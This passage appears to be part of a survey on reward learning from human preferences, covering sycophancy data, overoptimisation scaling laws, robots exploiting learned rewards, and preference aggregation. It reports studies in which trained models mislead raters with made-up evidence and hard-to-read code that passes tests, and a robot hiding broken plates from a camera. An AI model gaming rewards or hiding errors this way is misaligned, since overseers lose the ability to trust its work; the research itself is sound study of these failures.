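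The 2023 analysis of Anthropic's dataset didn't separate flattery from agreeing with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did so in that dataset, in Chatbot Arena and in Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In tests, its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

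The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
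| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People do prefer answers that agree with the user, but only weakly, as in the 2023 study, and much of that preference comes from cases in which the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured answers that supported invalid claims about morals or relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the general claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They add that even justified agreement could mislead a reward model, which may learn that agreement is good without learning when it is justified.

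These figures aren't adjusted for other features of the answers, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was also clearer or kinder. The differences between datasets are perhaps more informative, because they suggest that what people reward depends partly on the role they are given. Anthropic asked paid workers to imagine they had written the request, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters were real users judging answers to their own prompts.

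### Raters misled by trained models

A mild bias in people's choices could become a serious problem if training teaches a model to exploit it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people check a model's answers before and after training.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a short program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct decisions and didn't tell participants which version of the model had produced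 an answer.

The researchers trained the question-answering model on two learned rewards, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This rule was meant to imitate a hurried person, but it was not learned from human judgements, so the programming result is only indirect evidence about preference learning.

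| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of human judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. After the models were trained on the task-specific reward, people judging their answers did worse than chance. The judges used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read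 code that passed the simple tests people tried.

Wen and colleagues described their training as standard, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim.

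The bugs affected how the models were made, not how people judged them, so the experiment still shows that a model can produce wrong answers that careful people accept more often. But it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters each, and date from 2023. A current model would be better at answering the questions and at defending a wrong answer.

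### Hiding a mistake instead of avoiding it

Lang and colleagues (2024) studied the same danger mathematically. In their theory, people see only part of what an agent does and judge it by how well they think things went, given what they saw. This happened with the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

Suppose the table-clearing robot can carry plates one at a time, which is slow but safe and has a true value of 6. It can instead carry the whole stack, which is worth 10 if nothing breaks and 0 if a plate breaks. A plate breaks half the time. The robot can then push the broken pieces under the sideboard, which lowers the value to −2 because someone may later cut a hand on them. The person watches through a camera that can't see under the sideboard, and assumes that nothing broke if the floor is clean.

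| Behaviour | True average value | Average value as judged |
|---|---|---|
| Carry plates one at a time | 6 | 6 |
| Carry the stack and leave any pieces in view | 5 | 5 |
| Carry the stack and hide any pieces | 4 | 10 |

A reward learned from this person's choices favours hiding the pieces, which is the worst of the three options. More choices from the same camera angle won't help. Training reinforces the behaviour that looks best, so this can happen without the robot intending to deceive her. If she learned that this robot hides its breakages, she would value a clean floor after it carries a stack at 4 instead of 10, and carrying plates one at a time would score highest.

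Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes people overestimate how well it has done. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which an agent wastes effort to stop people from underestimating it. Suppose the robot puts plates away out of view. The result is worth 6, but the person suspects some plates are chipped and values it at 4. Holding each plate up to the camera first would take time worth 1 point and remove her doubt, so the true and judged values would both be 5. The learned reward is higher when the robot shows her the plates, although she would be better off if it didn't. Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, discusses both problems in an interview with Filan (2024), *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*.

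They proved that, if people judge in this way and provide unlimited choices, the policy that looks best to them is either truly the best or shows at least one of these two faults. Knowing what people can see and what they believe about the rest sometimes makes it possible to recover the true reward, but not always. The theorem doesn't establish how often training would produce such behaviour, or how bad it would be.

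### Paid raters and short tasks

Most of the people in these experiments were paid for a short task. Knox and colleagues paid $5 a session, or about $15 an hour, and excluded nearly two-thirds of the participants. Excluding them was reasonable for comparing choice models, but it removed many of the confused and inattentive answers that a developer would have to deal with. People may also choose differently when they know what their answers are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites studies in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

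The experiments used a narrow range of tasks: vans on a grid, tilted bars, chatbot answers, reading questions and short programs. The longest judgement took ten minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, and experts with more time might have caught many of the errors. But people now ask AI agents for work that would take an expert hours to check, and none of these experiments tested how well anyone judges such work.

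## Experiments on agents that optimise a learned reward

### Why optimisation finds mistakes

People compare only a small share of the behaviour an agent can produce, so a learned reward is bound to contain errors. Training and planning both select the behaviour that scores highest, which may score well because it is good or because its learned reward is too high.

Suppose the table-clearing robot considers 100 plans. Their true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The plan with the highest learned reward will score about 3.5 above average, but its true value will be only about 1.8 above average, because half of its apparent advantage is error. A robot choosing by true value would pick a plan about 2.5 above average.

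In general, the share of the advantage that is real is

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They point out that errors of this kind can't make the true reward fall. If the robot considered 10,000 plans, the one it chose would still tend to be better than the one it would choose from 100. The true reward falls only if the errors get worse as the agent moves away from the behaviour that people compared. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the learned reward keeps rising with length even when an answer is far too long.

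### Features that only accompany success

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in three simulated tasks. A robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on someone's arm. They produced runs of varying quality by replacing some of a capable agent's actions with random ones. A simulated chooser compared the runs by true reward, and a network learned from 52,326 of its choices. This is exactly the number of pairs among 324 runs, so the data probably covered far fewer situations than the total suggests.

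| Task | New choices predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The unsuccessful agents earned more of the learned reward than the successful ones, so poor optimisation doesn't explain their failures. In the reaching task, the unsuccessful agents averaged 45 points and the successful ones averaged 3.4.

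The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training data, faster joints coincided with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave a small bonus for speed. The agent could collect a large bonus by spinning much faster than anything in the data. In the feeding task, almost every run had approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to give higher rewards for smaller signed distances. A spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth has a distance of −10, which earns more than the 0 it would have at the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

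Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. It didn't fix the feeding robot, because the spoon's position is relevant and the reward network had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward. Hiding a relevant input was harmful. When the reward network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought an empty spoon to the patient's mouth and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network could observe it. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so in this task the reward had to depend on the food even though the policy didn't.

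The scratching robot failed even when Tien and colleagues combined perfect choices with more data and all the relevant measurements. It improved sharply once they gave the network an extra input recording whether a proper scratch had taken place, so learning from choices worked here only after they had defined much of the goal by hand.

Noisier choices led to much worse policies, although the rewards learned from them sometimes predicted new choices as well as rewards learned from less noisy choices. One noisy chooser followed the Bradley–Terry probabilities. That kind of noise makes choices more informative when data is unlimited, but it did not help with the amount of data available here.

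### Curves of true against learned reward

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how the true reward changes as a language model optimises a learned one. Asking people would have cost too much, because measuring such small differences takes a great many judgements. Instead, the true reward came from a model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on people's choices for InstructGPT, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and counted the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the one chosen. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices.

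A language model with 1.2 billion parameters optimised each learned reward in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.4 for 16 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. The gold score followed

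best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the gain disappears. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, reinforcement learning raises the gold score to a peak of about 1.4 at d = 2.7. By d = 7.4 the gain has gone, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started. The learned reward keeps rising, so it gives no sign of the peak.

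Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula in this way, though it also extrapolated well from short distances to longer ones.

Larger reward models held up better under optimisation. With reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, but β fell steadily. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak out to d = 4.5 and raises its height to 1.8. More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 choices. Training on four times as many choices improved the results, but training four times on the same choices did not.

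Policy size mattered less than would be expected from Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better gold score than the smaller one and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same distance and it exploited the learned reward about as much. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. Both policies were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and the paper warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

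Later papers extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

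√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of choices and K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed. Once K is large enough, only more choices help, and they help slowly. Squaring their number, from 1,000 to a million, would raise the limit on performance by about 41%.

In all these experiments, the researchers measured the result with a model instead of people. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the curves therefore leave out a second gap, between what people choose and what they want. For example, the camera trick with the simulated hand would look like a success on such a curve.

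### A robot that plans with a learned reward

A robot can also use a learned reward to choose among plans without any further training. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens when it searches harder for a high score. Their planner starts from a policy that copies recorded behaviour. At each step it makes 256 noisy variations of that policy's next 20 actions, simulates them and adds up the learned reward for each. It then averages the variations, giving each a weight proportional to

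exp(learned return / λ)

and carries out the first action of the average before planning again. A small λ means a harder search. If one variation scores 0.1 more than another, it gets 3% more weight when λ is 3 and about 22,000 times as much when λ is 0.01. The planner used the exact simulator, so it never mispredicted the physics.

The choices came from crowd-workers, a simulated chooser, and Bakshi and Bose themselves. The crowd-workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips of a two-legged running robot and 2,000 of a one-legged hopping robot. Their choices matched the true ranking on 73% of the running pairs and 64% of the hopping pairs. For a robot arm that had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window, the simulated chooser, which had Bradley–Terry noise, matched the true ranking on 86% to 88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose compared drawer and plate clips side by side in random order,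 without knowing the true returns. When they could tell which clip was better, they were right about 97% of the time.

| | Running, 2,000 crowd choices | Hopping, 2,000 crowd choices | Drawer, 500 simulated choices | Drawer, 300 choices by one author | Plate, 500 simulated choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy without planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
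| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

Hard search with a learned reward cut the true return by up to 76% compared with the copied policy. The worst case was the drawer task with human choices, where the robot opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, although the copied policy had opened it in 10 of 10. Across the experiments, the learned rewards still predicted 75% to 97% of the choices held back for testing. The reward learned from the human drawer choices was the most accurate, at 97%.

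The hopping result is weaker evidence against the learned reward, because hard search did badly even with the true reward. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed falls that came later. Search did help in the window task with every number of choices tested, and 2,000 simulated choices made hard search safe for the drawer, though not for the plate.

The reward learned from accurate human choices failed because the person couldn't tell the two options apart in 55 of the 300 pairs. Bakshi and Bose fitted new rewards to the same pairs. When they ordered every pair by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 undecided pairs instead, it never opened the drawer, even though all the other pairs were in the correct order. A planner chooses among small variations of one plan, so it depends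 on distinctions that people find hard to make. In recordings, the robot with the human-trained reward pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The robot with the reward trained on simulated choices parked its hand in a corner that the training data didn't cover.

Other forms of search had the same problem. A reward network that scored camera images predicted 87% of held-out drawer choices, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. Bakshi and Bose also tried best-of-n with single actions instead of plans. With a reward learned from 500 simulated choices, picking the highest-scoring of 16 noisy actions gave worse results than picking one at random.

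### When a planner can guarantee a gain

Bakshi and Bose derived a limit on how much search can be trusted. Take N proposed plans, and let wᵢ be the weight of plan i relative to equal weighting, so that wᵢ = 1 for every plan means no search. The distance moved is

s = √[ (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)² ]

which is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Let σ be the standard deviation of the learned reward's error across the proposals. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't count, because it can't affect which plan wins. The gain from search is the weighted average return minus the plain average, and

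|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ × s

Search can therefore fall short of its promise by at most the spread of the errors times the distance moved. The guaranteed gain is what remains after subtracting that product:

guaranteed gain = predicted gain − σs

Suppose the predicted returns of 256 plans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. Taking only the top plan has a predicted gain of about 2.8, but s is 16, so the true result could be as much as 5.2 worse than the average plan. Spreading the weight equally over the best quarter of plans lowers the predicted gain to 1.3, but s is 1.7, so the true gain is guaranteed to be at least about 0.4.

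If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the predicted returns, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain, because errors could account for all the differences between the predictions. The safest option is then to give every plan equal weight. If σ is smaller, the best guarantee comes from weights that increase linearly with the predicted return, with the worst plans given zero weight. The search should stop intensifying when λs = σ.

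This is a worst case, and real errors won't usually line up so exactly with the plans the planner ranks highest. When Bakshi and Bose supplied the true σ, the rule lost nothing at any of 2,042 states. Ordinary hard search often gained more on average, but at its worst state in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that plans at every step has many chances to meet such a state. The guarantee also covers only a single choice among plans. On the plate task, most of the loss came from plans that looked good for 20 steps but worked poorly when the robot kept replanning.

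σ is unknown in real applications, and accuracy on held-out choices is a poor guide to it. One drawer reward predicted 88% of those choices correctly, yet its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. The hopping reward was learned from much less accurate choices, but its correlation was 0.66.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

In Gao and colleagues' curves, overoptimisation eventually lowers the overall score, so a developer who can measure success will notice it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that grows while the success rate rises. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained it on Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores robots from camera images and an instruction. As a control, they trained the same policy on a simulator signal that measured whether the task was complete.

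| | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change after training on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change after training on task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect. Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on task completion.

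Robometer looks accurate because most of the robot's early failures are obvious. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a failure in which the robot opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. These wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts.

The formula that Rafailov and colleagues used for the best policy under a KL penalty explains the result. It multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(reward/β), so under light optimisation an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. If every attempt got the average score for its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while low-scoring failures would become less common.

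A developer can check this condition before training. Someone has to sort 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. Luo and colleagues applied the check to a robot that had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, and predicted that wrong-cube stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

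They also found a fix. After each attempt, the program put every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it had started, rendered new images and had Robometer score those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and the trained robot did about as well as the one trained on task completion. The fix adds a handwritten rule to the learned reward, and it works because the designers knew which objects shouldn't count. The check has a similar limit, since someone must think of the wrong-drawer failure before looking for it.

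### Fresh choices, ensembles and penalties

Bakshi and Bose compared several general remedies on their planner. The table gives true returns under hard search, except in the last row.

| Remedy | Drawer, 500 simulated choices | Drawer, 300 choices by one author | Plate, 500 simulated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Cautious ensemble | 801 | 261 | 406 |
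| Half the choices on the planner's own behaviour | 834 | – | – |
| The same, with a cautious ensemble | 975 | – | – |
| Search limited by 100 extra comparisons | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Copied policy without planning | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

Bakshi and Bose trained a first reward on 250 comparisons of recorded clips, then used the other 250 of their 500 comparisons on what the planner did with that reward. Only the combination of these fresh choices and an ensemble beat the copied policy, which needs no reward. The combination worked as well as 2,000 comparisons of recorded clips. The labels were simulated, but the benefit of fresh choices agrees with what Ibarz and colleagues found with people's choices in Atari games.

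Gao and colleagues estimated from their curves how much fresh choices might help a language model. If the model covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward for each, the final gold score should rise by βd ln k. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single stage ending at d = 5 gives a score of about 1.0, and four stages would give 4.4. The estimate assumes that each new reward is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

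A cautious ensemble consists of five networks trained on the same choices. It averages their scores and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. The ensemble helped when the planner had found strange states that the networks scored differently. It made little difference for the human drawer choices and slightly lowered the return on the plate task, probably because all five networks had made the same mistake. Their disagreement understated the real error by a factor of up to 2.8.

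Penalties for straying from the starting policy were less useful than their popularity suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but gave no better gold score at the same distance from the starting policy, though they warned that other training settings might change this. When Tien and colleagues penalised their agents for leaving the training data, the agents performed worse, because the penalty came from another network that they could exploit. The chi-squared penalty, which theory favours, gave about the same true return in the planner as the ordinary exponential weights did at the same distance. For Luo and colleagues' robot, gentler optimisation only slowed the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

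The safest remedy in the table adjusts how hard the planner searches. Someone ranks the two proposals in each of 100 pairs generated by the planner, and c is the share of pairs that the learned reward ranks the same way. The estimated correlation between the learned and true returns is sin(π(c − ½)), which is 0.31 if c is 60% and zero if c is 50%. The planner uses this correlation to estimate σ, and stops searching if the correlation is zero or negative. With the human drawer choices, the planner stopped searching for this reason, so it averaged its variations and opened the drawer every time.

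In the table, the 100 rankings came from the true return, which a real developer doesn't have. The robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs when the author whose choices had trained the reward did the ranking, and in all 10 when the other author did it. After a correction for the many pairs that the first author had called ties, that author's rankings also led to 10 successes. A person who judges both the training clips and the proposals may make the same mistakes twice, and the check can't detect those mistakes. These results come from two people and one task, so they show that this problem can occur but not how common it is.

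### Giving reasons with choices

The rewards Tien and colleagues learned went wrong because a choice doesn't show which feature mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tested whether a short reason for the choice can supply the missing information. Simulated robots had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each task's training data the larger cube was always the same colour. A network could therefore predict every training choice from colour alone, but the test swapped the colours.

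A language model turned the reason, "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space where the network represents behaviour. The training method split each representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. It then required the first part to explain the choice and kept the remainder's contribution about equal for both options.

With two tasks in the training data, accuracy on picking up the larger cube after the colour swap was 60% without reasons and 82% with them. The effect was larger when the network saw only images, where accuracy rose from 17% without reasons to 71% with them. The 17% means that the network was mostly following colour. In the version without images, giving reasons for a quarter of the choices was enough to reach 78%. But the benefit varied, and in a four-task version, adding reasons lowered accuracy on pulling the cube from 91% to 86%.

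A program supplied the reasons as well as the choices. Real people may not know why they preferred something, or may give the reason that sounds best.

### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers who know that a learned reward favours some irrelevant feature can try to remove that bias directly. Length is the usual target, because language models often learn that longer answers score higher. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, warn that the policy may then exploit another feature instead. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on a published reward model and subtracted a charge for length:

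new reward = learned reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

As the penalty weight λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy.

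Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes words, and that reward models score the remaining confident tone more highly. The experiment shows that the penalty reduced accuracy, but it is less clear that it did so by making answers more confident. Confidence rose by only 4 points, and short answers may have been less accurate because the model had less room to work things out.

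Published corrections for length bias have similar problems. Lamparth and colleagues applied one to five reward models, and the average size of the correlation between reward and length across a standard set of prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected rewards now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also found that a length correction didn't prevent overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

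Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. Their proof uses four cases that have identical test results and differ only in the policy that training starts from. After training, one policy is better with no side effects, one is better but has a new bias, one is no better and has a new bias, and one is worse because the correction went too far.

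The solution is to examine the model's answers after training and measure other features besides the one being corrected. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of the 30 published works they surveyed on such corrections reported enough to rule out a new bias. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more different starting policies. Even then, the policy may have shifted to a feature that nobody measured.

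## Fitting one reward to the choices of many people

The Bradley–Terry model treats a set of choices as if one person had made them all, with some random errors. Developers usually pool choices from many people who disagree, and the learned reward's inputs don't include who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. The term covers anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward, such as their income, the instructions they were following or the day of the week.

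### A majority preference that the scores reverse

Suppose people compare three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Sixty percent rank A above B and B above C, and the other 40% rank B above C and C above A. They never make mistakes, and they compare every pair equally often. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
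| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest total. As in Xing's example, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the options in the same order as the totals, with B about 0.3 above A and A about 1.2 above C. The model predicts that 42% of people will choose A over B, but 60% do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this is how the fit always works if the data are unlimited, the pairs are random and every answer can have any score. The scores then rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted the rule for elections in the 18th century. The mathematics behind the result is also old. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it to Zermelo's work on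 chess ratings. When the fit is as good as possible, every answer satisfies

total wins predicted by the model = total wins in the data

An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

Whether B is the wrong answer depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which their choices don't show. Suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. On average, B is worth 0.94 and A is worth 0.6. Now suppose the majority values B at 0.1 and the minority values C at 0.9. A is still worth 0.6, but B is worth 0.46 and C 0.36. Everyone makes the same choices in both cases, so no method that uses only the choices can rank the answers correctly in both. In the second case, the fitted scores still put B first, even though the majority prefers the more valuable answer in every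 pair.

Hidden context does less harm when it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value, because the scores then rank answers by their average value. This may be roughly true of careless mistakes, but not of an answer that matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If reading about the grant is worth −1 point to 80% of users and +20 points to the other 20%, its average value is 3.2 points. The learned reward will still discourage the chatbot from mentioning the grant, because most choices go against it.

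Borda's rule tends to favour broadly acceptable answers. This can produce a sensible compromise, but critics object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### Paraphrases, majority labels and tactical answers

The Borda ranking also depends on which other answers people see. Without C, A comes first because it beats B by 60% to 40%. A also comes first with C included if a language model writes A in four wordings that people like equally. Each version of A then wins 54% of its comparisons, and B wins 52%. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so the learned reward may partly reflect how many versions of each answer the model generated. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each answer less weight when many others resemble it, although someone still has to decide how to measure resemblance.

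Some developers reduce the choices for each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward. In the example, A then beats both other answers and comes first. Fitting the reward to these labels is equivalent to using the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Using majority labels to remove noise from the data therefore also changes which answer the policy will favour.

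People can also gain by answering dishonestly. If the 60% majority pretended to rank C above B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Paid raters who don't know how others are choosing, and may never use the system, probably have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

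Because real reward networks calculate scores from shared features, they can contradict even a unanimous preference. Suppose a reward can depend only on length. Everyone prefers a 50-word answer to a 210-word one, and the 210-word answer to a 200-word one, so they also prefer the 50-word answer to the 200-word one. The best fit penalises length because that explains two of these three comparisons, but it then scores the 200-word answer above the 210-word one. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that a wide range of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry, can fail in similar ways.

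### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. One version learns a mean and a standard deviation, using the same formula for choices as Fang and colleagues' later model. Another learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced values. A wide spread suggests that people disagree about an answer or are judging it by different criteria. For a whole dataset, the measure is

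r² = variance of the answers' means / (variance of the means + average variance within each answer)

A low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation.

They tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset of paid workers' choices. The workers had judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful, but the reward networks' training data didn't show which criterion applied. The version that outputs means and standard deviations had an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The other version also gave its lowest figure for the combined data, so the method detected the mixture.

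The researchers then tested the learned reward on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also tried a cautious score, set low enough that the answer's value should exceed it 99% of the time.

| Learned reward | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness choices predicted |
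|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced values, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

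Learning a distribution reduced the jailbreak rate only when combined with the cautious score, which penalises answers that are very good by one criterion and very bad by the other. The experiment tested only the rewards, not chatbots trained on them.

Caution is sometimes the wrong response to disagreement. Students also disagree about the Pell Grant information, so a cautious score might discourage it even more. The method can flag such an answer for developers to examine, but it can't identify who disagrees or measure how much each group stands to lose. It also treats the values of two answers as independent, although the same person judges both.

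### How much welfare the choices can hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad the results could get for people on average. In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley–Terry rule based on their own values. Distortion is the worst case of

best achievable average value / average value the method achieves

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get half of what was possible.

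The difference in value is multiplied by a number k before it enters the Bradley–Terry formula, so a larger k means more consistent choices. If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of cases, k is about 4.6. Suppose 19% of people value X at 1 and Y at 0, while the other 81% value Y at 0.1 and X at 0. Their choices split about evenly, although X is worth more than twice as much on average (0.19 against 0.08). The minority chooses X almost every time, so the greater strength of its preference adds little to X's share of the choices. If X is one of many answers and the rest are all like Y, every pair splits evenly and no method can find X from these choices.

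Gölz and colleagues proved that, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

however many people take part. With k at 4.6, the limit is 2.34, so the best possible guarantee is about 43% of the achievable average value.

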